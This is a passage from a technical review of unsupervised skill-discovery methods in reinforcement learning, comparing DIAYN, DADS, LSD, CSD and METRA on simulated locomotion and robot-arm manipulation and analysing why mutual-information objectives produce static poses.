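The most detailed comparison is by Park and colleagues (2022). They trained DIAYN, DADS and four other earlier methods alongside LSD, repeated every experiment eight times, and reported 95% confidence intervals. They trained for 2 million episodes of up to 200 steps on Ant and HalfCheetah, and for 1 million episodes of up to 1,000 steps on Humanoid. They standardised each state variable before training.

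Without the x-y prior, DIAYN and DADS learned to hold different postures on Ant. Each skill label consisted of two real numbers, and using five did not help. IBOL was the only earlier method that travelled without the prior. It first trains a low-level controller, which also does not receive its horizontal position, to make distant states easier to reach. LSD had the highest state coverage (the number of 1-by-1 cells entered over 200 trajectories) on both Ant and Humanoid, beating even the methods for which a person had chosen the important variables.

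The claim about Humanoid is weaker. The other methods' skills there either covered little ground or went in few directions. Neither is the same as holding a pose, and a Humanoid that always walks in the same direction is still moving. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence of static-skill collapse on Ant than on Humanoid.

On Ant and HalfCheetah, DIAYN and DADS also had a smaller average displacement than a random policy. An untrained agent should change the state about as much as a random policy does, so training must have made these robots move less, rather than merely failing to teach them to move.

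Park and colleagues think this is natural, because a discriminator can recover the label more accurately from a steady, predictable trajectory. But a randomly acting Ant flails its legs, so it can score higher than one that holds a pose even if neither leaves the starting point. Only the overhead plots show that the trained robots also failed to travel.

### More training, less useful skills

In the hurdle test, a controller used eight discrete HalfCheetah skills and earned a reward of 1 for each hurdle the robot cleared. Park and colleagues compared skills from 500,000 and 2 million episodes of training (up to 100 million and 400 million simulation steps). The controller scored worse with the later skills from DIAYN and DADS than with the earlier ones, but better with the later skills from LSD. The researchers attribute the decline to the mutual information objective, which usually favors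 predictable and therefore static skills.

This is the paper's most informative result because it helps separate explanations that can't be separated using the poses on Ant alone. More training should have raised the score if DIAYN had not finished learning, and left it roughly flat if the skills had been fixed poses from the start and nothing rewarded a change. The score fell instead, which suggests that continuing to optimise the objective made the skills worse for this task.

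An agent that loses useful movement during training must have some reason to prefer stillness, and metric invariance and saturation don't provide one. One possible reason is predictability, which is the one Park and colleagues give. Another is the per-step reward for becoming recognisable early. The ease of poses alone would explain why an agent starts with them, but not why it would later give up better skills.

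The falling score is only indirect evidence that the skills move less as training continues. A long training run might instead damage the networks in some general way. LSD improved over the same period, which counts against this explanation because LSD has the same components as DIAYN and trains with the same algorithm, but the problem could still be specific to the models that DIAYN and DADS learn. The decline was also found with only one robot on one task. On two other tasks, in which Ant had to turn or flip to a target orientation, the LSD paper reports that LSD did best but does not describe a decline for the other methods.

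Eysenbach and colleagues had reported a better result on a similar course. Their Half Cheetah controller quickly learned to jump boxes 25 centimetres high and 3 metres apart. It chose a DIAYN skill every 10 steps, while the later controller chose one every 25. The two findings are compatible if the original skills were trained for much less time. The DIAYN paper's training curves for two simpler environments stop at about a million steps, a hundredth of the training used for even the earlier set of skills in the 2022 test. However, experiments on other robots suggest that short training does not reliably prevent poses.

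### A shorter run with discrete skills

Park, Lee and colleagues repeated the locomotion comparison in 2023 while testing another new method, Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD), which gives larger rewards for state changes that the current skills rarely produce. This time they trained DIAYN and DADS with 16 discrete skills for 200,000 episodes on Ant and HalfCheetah, a tenth as many episodes as before. They again ran each method eight times, with standardised states and no x-y prior.

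According to Park, Lee and colleagues, DIAYN and DADS learned only posing skills, which did not vary the robot's location at all. The researchers plotted the paths from all eight runs, so the result does not depend on which runs they chose to show.

The new runs make two explanations of the 2022 poses less likely. One is the use of continuous labels, which the original DIAYN did not have. Combined with a fixed-variance discriminator, these labels put an unusually low cap on the reward. The other is excessive training. Skills can evidently be static after only 200,000 episodes (at most 40 million steps).

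This fits a little awkwardly with the hurdle result. If HalfCheetah was already posing after 200,000 episodes, it is unclear what useful movement it could still lose between 500,000 and 2 million. The experiments used different numbers of skills, eight and 16, which might matter. "Posing" might also cover a range of behaviour. A robot that switches poses every 25 steps has to move its legs, and a controller might get some forward motion out of that. This motion would disappear as the poses became more rigid. Measuring displacement at several points in training would help settle the question.

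### DeepMind Control

DIAYN has also learned static skills outside Gym. DeepMind Control is another collection of simulated robots, including a two-legged Walker and a four-legged Quadruped. *CIC* (2022), by Laskin, Liu and colleagues, introduces Contrastive Intrinsic Control and compares it with earlier methods. Methods like DIAYN mapped the skill labels to a small set of static behaviours, whereas CIC produced flips, jumps and locomotion. The paper also cites 2021 work that found static "yoga" poses from DIAYN on DeepMind Control.

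*Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (Laskin, 2022) shows examples of the static skills after 2 million steps. This is far fewer steps than in the Ant experiments, so a robot does not need hundreds of millions of steps to settle into poses.

These observations come from watching the robots and don't include a count of how many skills were static. The phrase "a small set" also casts doubt on the diagnosis, because a discriminator could not have told all the skills apart if many labels led to the same few poses. DIAYN's problems on DeepMind Control may therefore have come partly from static-skill collapse and partly from different labels producing the same behaviour.

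Laskin also compared two versions of Hopper. In Gym, the episode ends when the robot loses its balance, while in DeepMind Control it runs for a fixed length even if the robot falls over. He trained three agents on each version and measured how much of the standard hopping reward they earned without training on it. One used DIAYN, and another used ICM, which rewards an agent for transitions that its model predicts badly. The third, the "Fixed" agent, received a reward of 1 at every step.

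DIAYN and the Fixed agent both beat ICM in Gym, but both collapsed in DeepMind Control. The Fixed agent's reward contains no information about skills, so it presumably scores well in Gym because episodes end early when the agent falls, and it must stay upright to keep collecting reward. DIAYN's reward, as originally defined, is also positive at every step once the discriminator beats chance, so it gives the same incentive.

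Eysenbach and colleagues found that some Hopper skills stood or hopped for the entire episode and earned at least 1,000 on the benchmark. Much of that score could come from the incentive to stay upright and have little to do with distinct skills, which weakens this part of the original evidence. That incentive does not explain the Hopper skills that hopped backwards or dived, because an agent whose only incentive was survival would have no reason to learn them.

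Laskin interprets the Hopper comparison differently. He argues that Gym limits the robot to a few behaviours by ending episodes early, and that DIAYN copes with those but struggles when an environment allows many more. He blames the way DIAYN approximates mutual information rather than the objective itself. Both interpretations can be true, since ending episodes early removes behaviours and also rewards survival.

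### Rival authors and changed settings

The reports of poses in 2022 and 2023 usually came from papers that introduced a new method, and a weak baseline makes a new method look better. The papers are also not fully independent. Seohong Park is the first author of both the LSD and CSD papers, the CSD locomotion code builds on the LSD code, and Pieter Abbeel is a co-author of both the CSD and CIC papers.

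One reason not to dismiss the comparisons on this account is that neither group simply ran the old methods with settings that suited the new one. For each method they tested, Park and colleagues searched over two discount factors and seven settings for the weight on random actions, including one that adjusts automatically during training. Park, Lee and colleagues kept the original implementation choices for DADS, such as its fixed output variance.

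Researchers with less of a stake have also seen static skills. Shixiang Gu, a co-author of the DADS paper, led the work on the Braxlines toolkit, in which Ant held slightly different poses when DIAYN used the full observation. Božić and colleagues, who defend DIAYN's treatment of unfamiliar states, got static positions on Half Cheetah and were surprised that it didn't run.

The comparisons still don't establish why Ant walked in the original DIAYN experiments but held poses in the 2022 ones, because several settings differed at once. The original DIAYN used discrete labels, a fixed weight of 0.1 on random actions and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and its learning algorithm reused old experience. The 2022 experiments on Ant mostly used continuous labels, a self-adjusting weight and 200-step episodes, and the agent learned only from fresh experience.

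Episode length is a plausible cause. In the earlier toy case, lengthening episodes from 200 steps to 1,000 cut the advantage of poses over walks from 30% to less than 5%, if later rewards count in full. But episode length can't be the only cause, because the Half Cheetah that Božić and colleagues trained with the original settings was also static. Chance may also play a part. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the random seed made little difference to their skills, but they repeated the skill-by-skill scores with five seeds only on Inverted Pendulum and Mountain Car, which are both far simpler than Ant.

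In these results, DIAYN with the full observation often, but not always, learned poses on Ant and HalfCheetah. The evidence that DADS learns skills that barely move is weaker, because it depends more on the two papers by Park and his co-authors, and because the Humanoid in the original DADS experiments walked with the full observation.

### VIC

In a table of earlier methods, Park and colleagues mark VIC, along with DIAYN and DADS, as having no preference for dynamic skills. They infer this about VIC from the form of its objective rather than from experiments, since VIC is not among the six baselines they trained.

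The same table marks APS, which adds an exploration bonus, as preferring dynamic skills, but when Park and colleagues trained APS on Ant, it failed to learn far-reaching locomotion, much like DIAYN. Judging by the objective alone would have overestimated how far the robot moved with APS, and might underestimate the distance with VIC.

The version of VIC that Eysenbach and colleagues ran on Half Cheetah was DIAYN with a learned prior over skills, so its discriminator still scored every state. They measured how many skills the agent kept using, not how far it moved, so their result gives little evidence about whether the skills were static poses.

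An experiment on LSD comes a little closer to a direct test of VIC. Park and colleagues derived LSD by rewriting VIC's objective for continuous skills, then tested it on Ant with parts of the older reward put back. Each change drastically reduced coverage. One variant compares the label with the change in a learned summary of the state, using the same squared error as continuous VIC, but it does so at every step, while VIC does so only at the end of the option. That delay removes one reason to prefer a quick pose but also makes walking harder to learn, so it isn't clear whether it would raise or lower coverage. A direct test would train VIC on Ant with the full state, reward it only for its final state, and measure how far it goes.

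## What they learned in manipulation

On Ant, a static skill meant that the robot stayed in place. A robot arm fixed to a table can fail differently, by moving through the air in a different way for each skill without ever moving the object it could be handling. Such skills are static when measured by the object's position but not by the gripper's.

Suppose the state consists of a robot part R (joint angles and gripper position) and an object part O. Mutual information then splits into two terms:

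I(R,O;Z) = I(R;Z) + I(O;Z|R)

The second term is the information the object adds about the skill once the arm's position is known. With eight skills, the total cannot exceed 3 bits. If the arm's position already identifies the skill, the first term is 3 bits and the second must be zero, so learning to push the object in eight directions would add nothing to the total. This holds even if the arm's movements are large.

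*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer (2020)* gives an example in which lifting the robot's hand 9 cm instead of 10 cm is enough to signal a different skill. The discriminator can detect the difference, but a person can't see it. The paper adds noise to the discriminator's input so that skills have to differ by more than the noise. That would discourage tiny differences, but the arm could still make large gestures without touching anything.

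### Fetch with the full state

Park, Lee and colleagues tested this in 2023 on Fetch, a simulated robot arm with one object on a table. They used three versions: FetchPush, FetchSlide (which has a slippery table) and FetchPickAndPlace (in which a two-fingered gripper can lift the object). They trained DIAYN and DADS, along with two methods that reward distance, LSD and their own CSD. Every method received the full state. They ran each method eight times in each environment, with each run lasting 80,000 episodes of 50 steps, or 4 million steps. Each skill label was two real numbers, or three in FetchPickAndPlace.

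"Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery" counted how many 0.1-by-0.1 cells the object reached. It also trained a controller to move the object to a random goal by choosing a new skill every 10 steps. The paper's method, CSD, did far better than the other methods on both measures. Its skills moved the object in many directions, while those of DIAYN, DADS and LSD mainly varied the arm's position.

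The object count can be above zero even if the object is never touched, because the object still occupies the cell where it starts. In *Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2020) placed the object at random on the table in each episode. With this setup, an untouched object would occupy several cells over many episodes. The plotted paths are better evidence of whether the object moved, and Park, Lee and colleagues show them for all eight runs, with the gripper and the object drawn separately.

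A different group saw much the same with DIAYN. In *SLIM*, Emukpere, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated Franka arm next to a 5 cm cube and plotted the cube's path for 100 random skills. DIAYN's skills hardly interacted with the cube. The task was harder than Fetch because the arm also controlled the gripper's orientation and the cube started in a wider range of positions.

### Kitchen

Park, Lee and colleagues ran their second test in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm can open a microwave, flip a light switch, move a kettle, and so on. They trained each method with 16 discrete skills for 40,000 episodes. They then ran 50 episodes with randomly drawn skills and checked which of 13 tasks the robot completed at least once.

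| Method | What it rewards | Tasks completed, out of 13 (average) |
|---|---|---|
| DADS | Predictable, distinct changes in the state | 0 |
| LSD | Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | 2 |
| DIAYN | Recognisable states | 4 |
| CSD | Distance weighted by difficulty | 10 |

DIAYN's 4 tasks are evidence that its robot sometimes moved the objects, but not that it learned four skills, because a single success in 50 episodes is enough for a task to count. An accident that happens in 2% of episodes has a 64% chance of happening at least once in 50. Five of the 13 tasks also involve the same kettle, including making it fall over.

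The same leniency applies to CSD, but a second test supports its result. Park, Lee and colleagues trained a controller to complete a requested task by switching between skills, this time using skills with continuous labels. The controller did much better with CSD's skills than with the other methods' skills, which suggests that CSD's successes were repeatable.

### Why ordinary distance did not help

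LSD was designed to fix the way mutual information ignores distance, yet it completed fewer kitchen tasks than DIAYN. Park, Lee and colleagues attribute this to LSD's use of Euclidean distance, which treats every state variable equally. A centimetre of gripper movement counts as much as a centimetre of object movement, and the gripper is far easier to move.

Suppose an arm can move its gripper 30 cm through empty air. If it moves the gripper just as far and also pushes the object 20 cm, the combined distance is √(30² + 20²), or 36 cm. The object adds only 20% to the reward, although pushing it reliably is much harder. If aiming for the object shortens the gripper's path to 20 cm, the total falls to 28 cm, which is less than the 30 cm the robot would get by ignoring the object.

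Rewarding distance therefore gives the robot some incentive to move the object, but often a weak one. Park, Lee and colleagues write that earlier methods give no incentive to focus on harder skills such as handling objects. That is true of mutual information once the arm alone is enough to identify the skill, but slightly too strong for LSD.

The cube experiment by Emukpere and colleagues shows that a reward for distance can sometimes be enough to make a robot move an object. LSD learned to push the cube and often knocked it off the table, which is consistent with such a reward because a falling cube travels further than one that stays put. However, LSD did not learn to grasp or lift the cube. Emukpere and colleagues obtained those skills by adding a reward for bringing the gripper close to the cube and a penalty for unsafe movements, with a separate network to estimate the long-term value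 of each reward.

### A distance that depends on difficulty

CSD keeps LSD's way of rewarding distance but replaces Euclidean distance with a learned one, in which rare changes count as longer. A model learns to predict the next state from the current one, as a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), using the transitions that the current skills produce. The distance from s to the next state s′ is

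d(s,s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

Apart from scaling and a constant, this is −log q(s′|s), the improbability of the transition under the current skills.

Suppose that in some state the model predicts the gripper's next position with a standard deviation of 20 mm and the object's with a standard deviation of 1 mm. A gripper that ends up 10 mm from its predicted position contributes (10/20)², or 0.25, to the distance. An object 10 mm from its predicted position contributes (10/1)², or 100, which is 400 times as much. Once the robot has learned to push the object, the object's standard deviation might grow to 10 mm. The same 10 mm difference would then contribute only 1, so the reward for a skill falls as the robot masters it.

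In the kitchen environment, Park, Lee and colleagues found that the learned distance for moving the sliding cabinet was large at first and fell once the robot could move its door. The largest incentives then shifted to other objects, including the kettle and the microwave.

#### Rescaling was not enough

The learned distance mostly stretches some state variables and shrinks others, so one might expect simple rescaling to work as well. Park, Lee and colleagues tested three variants of LSD on the Fetch tasks:

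- LSD+preset divided each state variable by its standard deviation under random actions.
- LSD+norm divided it by a running average of the standard deviation of its changes during training.
- LSD+dual left the scale alone but enforced the distance constraint the way CSD does, with an adjustable penalty in place of spectral normalisation.

None of the three learned to manipulate the object. LSD+preset may have failed partly because of how the object is placed. If the object's starting position varies between episodes, that variation adds to the standard deviation of its position even when the robot never touches it, so dividing by the standard deviation does little to magnify the object's movements.

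LSD+norm is more like CSD, because an object that rarely moves has small changes, which normalization scales up. With the numbers above, 10 mm of object movement would count as 10 units and 10 mm of gripper movement as 0.5, a ratio of 20. CSD squares the differences, which gives the ratio of 400. CSD also uses a different scale in each state and ignores changes that the model already predicts. The experiment rules out these simple fixes, but it does not show which of CSD's differences matters most, and none of the variants combined running rescaling with CSD's way of enforcing the constraint.

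### When the model sees only the object

The older remedy is to give the discriminator only the object's position. The objective is then I(O;Z), so moving the arm without moving the object earns no reward. This is the manipulation counterpart of the x-y prior.

Two papers by Seohong Park and his co-authors seem to conflict. In the 2022 paper, LSD moved the Fetch object in many directions and even lifted it, but in the 2023 paper, the same method mainly moved the arm. The results differ because the earlier experiments had restricted the learned model to the object, as a footnote in the later paper points out.

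| | Fetch experiments in 2022 | Main Fetch experiments in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the learned model reads | Object only | Full state |
| Extra reward for DIAYN and DADS | Yes, for controlling the object | None |
| Training episodes | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Policy and model updates per episode | 20 | 10 |
| Result for LSD | Moved the object in many directions | Mainly moved the arm |

The 2023 runs had ten times as many episodes and five times as many updates, so too little training cannot explain their worse results. Their networks were smaller, with 256 units per layer instead of 1,024, so the two experiments are not a perfectly controlled comparison. But Park, Lee and colleagues also ran all four methods with object-only input in 2023, and they report that the earlier methods mostly do not work without it. CSD with the full state was roughly as good as the best earlier method with object-only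 input, and CSD improved when its input was also restricted to the object.

Even with object-only input, LSD learned to pick up the object in only three of eight runs on FetchPickAndPlace, while CSD did so in all eight. LSD mostly threw the object, which is an easy way to make it travel far, as waving is for the gripper.

#### The extra reward in 2022

In 2022, Park and colleagues gave DIAYN and DADS a second form of help by combining them with a reward called MUSIC. *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) had introduced this reward for tasks like these. LSD still covered more cells without MUSIC than either method did with it.

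Zhao and colleagues tested DIAYN on the pick-and-place task, giving its discriminator only the object's position. The robot rarely learned to lift the object and mostly pushed or flicked it. They explain that DIAYN learns no skills until the gripper touches the object, which seldom happens early in training. Before contact, the object's position is unrelated to the skill, so the discriminator can only guess and the reward is zero whatever the arm does.

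MUSIC rewards the mutual information between the gripper's position and the object's position. In an example that Zhao and colleagues plotted, this mutual information was nearly zero when the gripper was not touching the object or was holding it still, and it rose when the two moved together. Any movement of the two together earns the reward, whichever skill is running. When Zhao and colleagues trained the robot with MUSIC and then DIAYN, it learned to pick up the object and carry it to different places depending on the skill.

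MUSIC is also based on mutual information, so it has no preference for moving the object far. The robot still learned to lift the object, because it cannot satisfy the objective by moving the arm alone. In this case, choosing which variables to relate was enough to get the object moving, without choosing a distance metric.

### What the restriction costs

As with the x-y prior, a person has to choose the relevant part of the state in advance. This is easy with one object on a table. In the kitchen, they would have to choose among the kettle, microwave, cabinets and other objects, or include them all and risk that the robot varies only the easiest one.

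The restriction also narrows the range of skills. Park, Lee and colleagues gave the restricted models only the object's three position coordinates in Fetch, so turning the object on the spot would earn no reward. DIAYN's objective still saturates, so small nudges to the object can be enough to satisfy it.

Researchers still use the restriction despite these costs. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation (2024)* applied it to all three of its skill-discovery baselines, LSD, DADS and DIAYN.

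*Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (2024)* proposes a less drastic alternative. It divides the state into factors, such as the robot and each object, and gives each factor its own part of the skill label. The arm can then vary without reducing the reward available for moving the object. A person or another learned model still has to define these factors.

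Separate factors do not solve the problem of rare contact. *Divide, Discover, Deploy (2025)* describes an attempt to teach a robot to move around and handle a box, with the box's position and orientation as a separate factor. The robot seldom touched the box, the reward from that factor was weak, and no meaningful skills emerged. Two exploration bonuses helped little. One rewarded the robot for reaching states that a model predicted badly, but the prediction error shrank before the robot learned to interact with the box. The other rewarded disagreement among several value estimates. This disagreement stayed high because the estimates were poor, and the robot's behaviour became unstructured.

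## Whether the missing distance is the cause

If robots hold poses because mutual information ignores distance, then rewarding distance should make them travel, and removing that reward should stop them. Two methods from 2022 and 2023 reward distance, and both taught Ant to walk with the full observation. In December 2024, another group argued that these methods work instead because they also drop a term that discourages exploration from the policy's reward.

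### The penalty in the Gaussian bound

Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD) started from a continuous version of VIC with the same unit-variance Gaussian discriminator as continuous DIAYN. Park and colleagues set the Gaussian's mean to φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), where φ is a neural network that turns a state into a vector with as many coordinates as the label. A label then describes a displacement in the space of φ's outputs, known as the latent space. If Δφ is the displacement that the robot actually produces, the squared error in the variational bound splits into three parts:

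−½‖z − Δφ‖² = Δφ·z − ½‖Δφ‖² − ½‖z‖²

The dot product Δφ·z is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, so it measures alignment. The second part is a norm penalty, which grows with the length of the displacement. The third part depends only on the label, which the agent can't change.

Suppose the label has length 1.25 and the latent displacement points exactly along it with length L. Alignment minus penalty is then 1.25L − ½L², which peaks at L = 1.25, where the displacement matches the label, and falls back to zero at L = 2.5. φ can produce a displacement of length 1.25 from any recognisable movement. If two skills differ by one degree of knee angle, φ only has to multiply the angle by a large enough number.

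LSD keeps the alignment term and drops the penalty. With nothing else in place, φ could now raise the reward without limit by multiplying its outputs, and the robot would not have to move at all. Park and colleagues therefore added a Lipschitz constraint, which requires ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every pair of states. It follows that

Δφ·z ≤ ‖z‖ ‖Δφ‖ ≤ ‖z‖ ‖s_T − s₀‖

The first step holds because a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the second follows from the constraint. The maximum reward therefore keeps growing with the distance between where the robot starts and where it ends. With a label of length 1.25, a robot that ends 0.05 units from its start can get at most 0.0625, while one that ends 10 units away can get up to 12.5.

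The alignment term is also a sum over single steps, because the intermediate values of φ cancel:

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z = Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))·z

LSD can therefore reward the robot at every step, as DIAYN does, while the total reward still depends only on where the robot ends up. If later rewards are not discounted, a robot that swings a leg out and back loses on the return whatever reward it gained on the way out.

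### Removing one part at a time

LSD thus differs from VIC's bound in two ways, the missing penalty and the added constraint. An ablation, in which researchers remove or replace parts of a method to see which ones matter, tested whether it needs both. Park and colleagues varied three parts of the reward on Ant and tried every combination:

- the comparison between φ and the label, which was DIAYN's squared error, a plain dot product, or a dot product of vectors rescaled to length 1
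- the states that φ read, which were the current state, the next state, the difference between the two, or (as in LSD) each state separately, with the outputs then subtracted
- the Lipschitz constraint, which was on or off

State coverage fell drastically whenever any part of LSD's reward was missing. Ant did not travel far with either the constrained version of DIAYN described earlier or the dot product without the constraint.

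This supports only a qualified version of the distance explanation. A metric helps if the objective keeps rewarding greater distance, and an unbounded reward helps if it is tied to real movement.

One of the combinations differs from LSD only in using the squared error, so it nearly isolates the effect of the norm penalty. This combination failed, but the penalty's size doesn't obviously explain why. If one step changes φ by 0.1 along a label of length 1.25, the alignment term is 0.125 and the penalty is only 0.005. Either Ant's steps are much larger than that in standardised units, or the squared error harms training in some other way.

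### A dependency measure that counts distance

Ozair and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in mutual information with a Wasserstein distance W, which counts how far probability has to move, and called the result the Wasserstein dependency measure:

I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z))

Ozair and colleagues used ordinary Euclidean distance for their images and wrote that the choice of metric should express prior beliefs about the task.

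If one skill always ends at position 0 and another, equally likely skill always ends at position D, the mutual information between skill and final position is log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any D above zero. The transport distance is measured from each skill's distribution to the mixture of both, which has half of its probability at each position. Turning one skill's distribution into the mixture means moving half of its probability over the distance D, so the transport distance is D/2. This is 0.5 centimetres for skills a centimetre apart and 5 metres for skills 10 metres apart.

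(The full definition also allows probability to move between labels. If changing the label costs c, and the costs of changing state and label add up, the measure is half of D or half of c, whichever is smaller. It then stops growing at c/2 unless labels are far apart.)

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, made this measure the objective for skill discovery. Their method, Metric-Aware Abstraction, uses a standard theorem to turn the transport problem into a search for a scoring function f(s,z). The Wasserstein distance equals the largest possible gap between f's average score on true pairs of states and labels and its average on randomly matched pairs, provided that f obeys a Lipschitz constraint. They then simplified the search in four steps:

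1. Write f as a dot product φ(s)·ψ(z) of two separate networks, each with its own constraint.
2. Consider only the final state of each episode, as VIC does.
3. Replace ψ(z) with the label z itself.
4. Choose labels that average zero, so that the randomly matched pairs contribute nothing.

The remaining objective is E[Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))·z], where the chosen metric constrains φ. For the two skills above, with labels −1 and +1, the best φ gives −D/2 and +D/2, so the objective is again D/2.

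This is LSD's objective. Park and colleagues point out that LSD was already maximising a Wasserstein dependency measure with Euclidean distance, though the LSD paper hadn't shown this. The derivation is approximate, because constraining φ and ψ separately is not equivalent to constraining f. Using z in place of ψ(z) also limits the objective to skills that move in straight lines through the latent space, which may reduce their variety.

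### Distance measured in steps

Euclidean distance makes little sense when the state is a camera image. A robot that walks across a room may change fewer pixels than one that waves a leg in front of the lens. METRA uses temporal distance instead, the smallest number of environment steps needed to get from one state to another. Its constraint is

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ temporal distance from x to y

If φ changes by at most 1 between any two consecutive states, it can change by at most k over a path of k steps, so the constraint holds for every pair of states. The program therefore only has to check the transitions it has recorded and doesn't need to compute these distances.

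Suppose Ant can get into any of its poses within 10 steps. With a label of length 1, moving into a pose then earns a total reward of at most 10. Holding the pose for the rest of the episode adds nothing, whereas in DIAYN it can keep earning reward. Walking 200 steps in one direction can earn up to 200, as long as there is no shorter route to the same place.

Temporal distance, the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, doesn't depend on how the states are written down. It stays the same if metres are changed to millimetres, or if a list of joint angles is replaced with an image that shows them all. METRA's exact objective is therefore invariant to re-encoding the states, just as mutual information is, yet it gives a higher score to walking than to holding different poses. So invariance alone can't explain why an objective ignores how far the robot travels. Mutual information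 also lacks any measure of distance, including one based on the robot's dynamics.

#### Results

The METRA paper covers five environments. In Ant and HalfCheetah the agent receives ordinary state readings, while in Quadruped, Humanoid and the robot kitchen it receives only 64-by-64-pixel camera images. Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods and trained most of them eight times. For Quadruped and Humanoid, they coloured the floor so that the robot's location was visible in the images.

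METRA was the only method that learned to move the Quadruped and the Humanoid in different directions from images. DIAYN and CIC explored little. Pure exploration methods behaved chaotically and failed to cover the ground even on Ant with ordinary state readings, where the joints can take a huge number of new configurations. Controllers that used METRA's skills did best or nearly best on five later tasks.

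Comparing METRA with LSD gives better evidence about the metric than comparing it with DIAYN, because METRA and LSD have the same form of reward. LSD learned to walk from state readings but not from images, as expected if Euclidean distance is useful between state readings and nearly meaningless between images. However, LSD enforces the constraint by rescaling the network's weights, while METRA uses an adjustable penalty, so the metric is not the only difference between them.

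METRA can still learn poses: with discrete labels, it also learned a backflip and a static posture. The number of labels or latent dimensions limits how many behaviours it can represent, and the objective favours those that reach states the most steps apart. Park and colleagues prove that a simplified, linear version of this objective is equivalent to principal component analysis (a method for finding the directions in which data vary most) with distance measured in steps.

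One weakness of METRA is that its latent distances are the same in both directions, while temporal distances may not be. A cube can fall off a table in a few steps, but the robot may have no way to put it back. The latent distance between two states can't exceed the shorter of the two temporal distances, so METRA undervalues changes that are quick to make and hard to undo.

### The case for mutual information

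*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that one can explain most of METRA's success without Wasserstein distances. MISL stands for mutual information skill learning. Benjamin Eysenbach, who led the work on DIAYN, is a coauthor. The paper analyzes the two things METRA trains, the network φ and the policy, separately.

#### How METRA trains φ

From here on, Δφ is the change in φ over a single step, and labels are vectors of length 1 with d coordinates, drawn evenly from all directions. Zheng and colleagues start from a discriminator that gives a label more probability the better it aligns with Δφ:

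q(z|s,s′) = p(z) exp(Δφ·z) / E_{z′}[exp(Δφ·z′)]

Here z′ is a label drawn at random. Putting this discriminator into the variational bound gives a contrastive bound, so called because it contrasts the true label with random ones:

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[Δφ·z] − E[log E_{z′} exp(Δφ·z′)]

Zheng and colleagues consider a bound on mutual information whose alignment term is the same as METRA's. In their second proposition, they state that the other term is approximately −‖Δφ‖²/(2d) when the steps are short, where d is the dimension of the labels. With two-dimensional labels the predicted coefficient, 1/(2d), is 0.25, and they measured 0.2309 on a trained Ant. METRA also enforces its constraint with a penalty on squared length, so they conclude that METRA's way of training φ approximately maximises the bound.

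METRA's theory limits the length of every transition, but its code uses a single adjustable weight for all of them. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the constraint as a limit on the average squared length, and prove in their first proposition that the best φ makes this average exactly 1. After 20 million steps of training on Ant, they measured an average of 0.9884 over 10,000 transitions. The individual values were spread out, so they infer that φ does not keep every transition within the limit.

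This account leaves out a cap in METRA's published algorithm, which credits each transition with 1 − ‖Δφ‖² but never with more than a small constant ε. Zheng and colleagues ignore ε because it is only 0.001, but a smaller ε makes the cap stricter. Suppose one transition has a squared length of 2, which is 1 over the limit. In a plain average, a single transition of length zero would offset it. With the cap, offsetting it takes at least 1,000 transitions below the limit. METRA's training constraint is therefore closer to a limit on every step than the first proposition suggests. METRA also doesn't penalise short steps, while the contrastive bound penalises steps of every length.

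An experiment supports their claim better than the algebra does. Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive bound, kept the rest of the method, and matched METRA's coverage on Ant. So φ does not have to come from an explicit Wasserstein objective.

#### How METRA trains the policy

DIAYN trains its discriminator and its policy on the same bound, but METRA's policy receives only part of its bound, the alignment term Δφ·z. Zheng and colleagues call the missing part an anti-exploration term. It is never positive, and it is zero only when φ doesn't change. Steps in random directions have an average alignment of zero, but the penalty still applies. The full bound therefore favours staying still until the policy has learned to match its movements to the labels.

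The simplest example has two skills, labelled +1 and −1, whose transitions change φ by +L and −L. A random label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the missing term is −log cosh L, where cosh L is the average of e^L and e^−L.

| Change in φ, L | Alignment term | Anti-exploration term | Full bound, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2.00 | −1.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10.00 | −9.31 | 0.69 |
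| 20 | 20.00 | −19.31 | 0.69 |

With two skills, the full bound cannot exceed log 2. The term that METRA leaves out makes it saturate there. Without that term, doubling the change in φ doubles the reward.

LSD had already left out the same term in 2022. Its labels come from a standard normal distribution, for which the average of exp(Δφ·z′) is exactly exp(½‖Δφ‖²). The anti-exploration term is then −½‖Δφ‖², the norm penalty from the Gaussian bound. For labels of length 1, it becomes −‖Δφ‖²/(2d) for short steps. The two differ by a factor of d because the squared length of a standard normal label averages d instead of 1. Park and colleagues dropped the term so that longer displacements would receive more reward, and Zheng and colleagues identify the same omission as the reason METRA explores.

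The third proposition tries to bring the shortened reward back into information theory. It states that the reward is a lower bound on

I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;Δφ)

This has the form of an information bottleneck, which keeps information about one variable and discards the rest. Taken literally, the inequality fails for continuous states. Two states determine Δφ exactly, so they share infinite information with it, just as a noiseless joint angle can carry unlimited information about a continuous label. The proof uses estimates of these quantities and several approximations, and it shows only that maximising the reward is approximately equivalent to maximising such a bound.

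The reward is no longer a bound on the mutual information between states and skills. In the last row of the table the reward is 20, but with two skills the mutual information can be at most 0.69 nats. The LSD paper says that its reward optimises neither a log-probability nor mutual information, and the same is true of METRA's.

### Contrastive Successor Features

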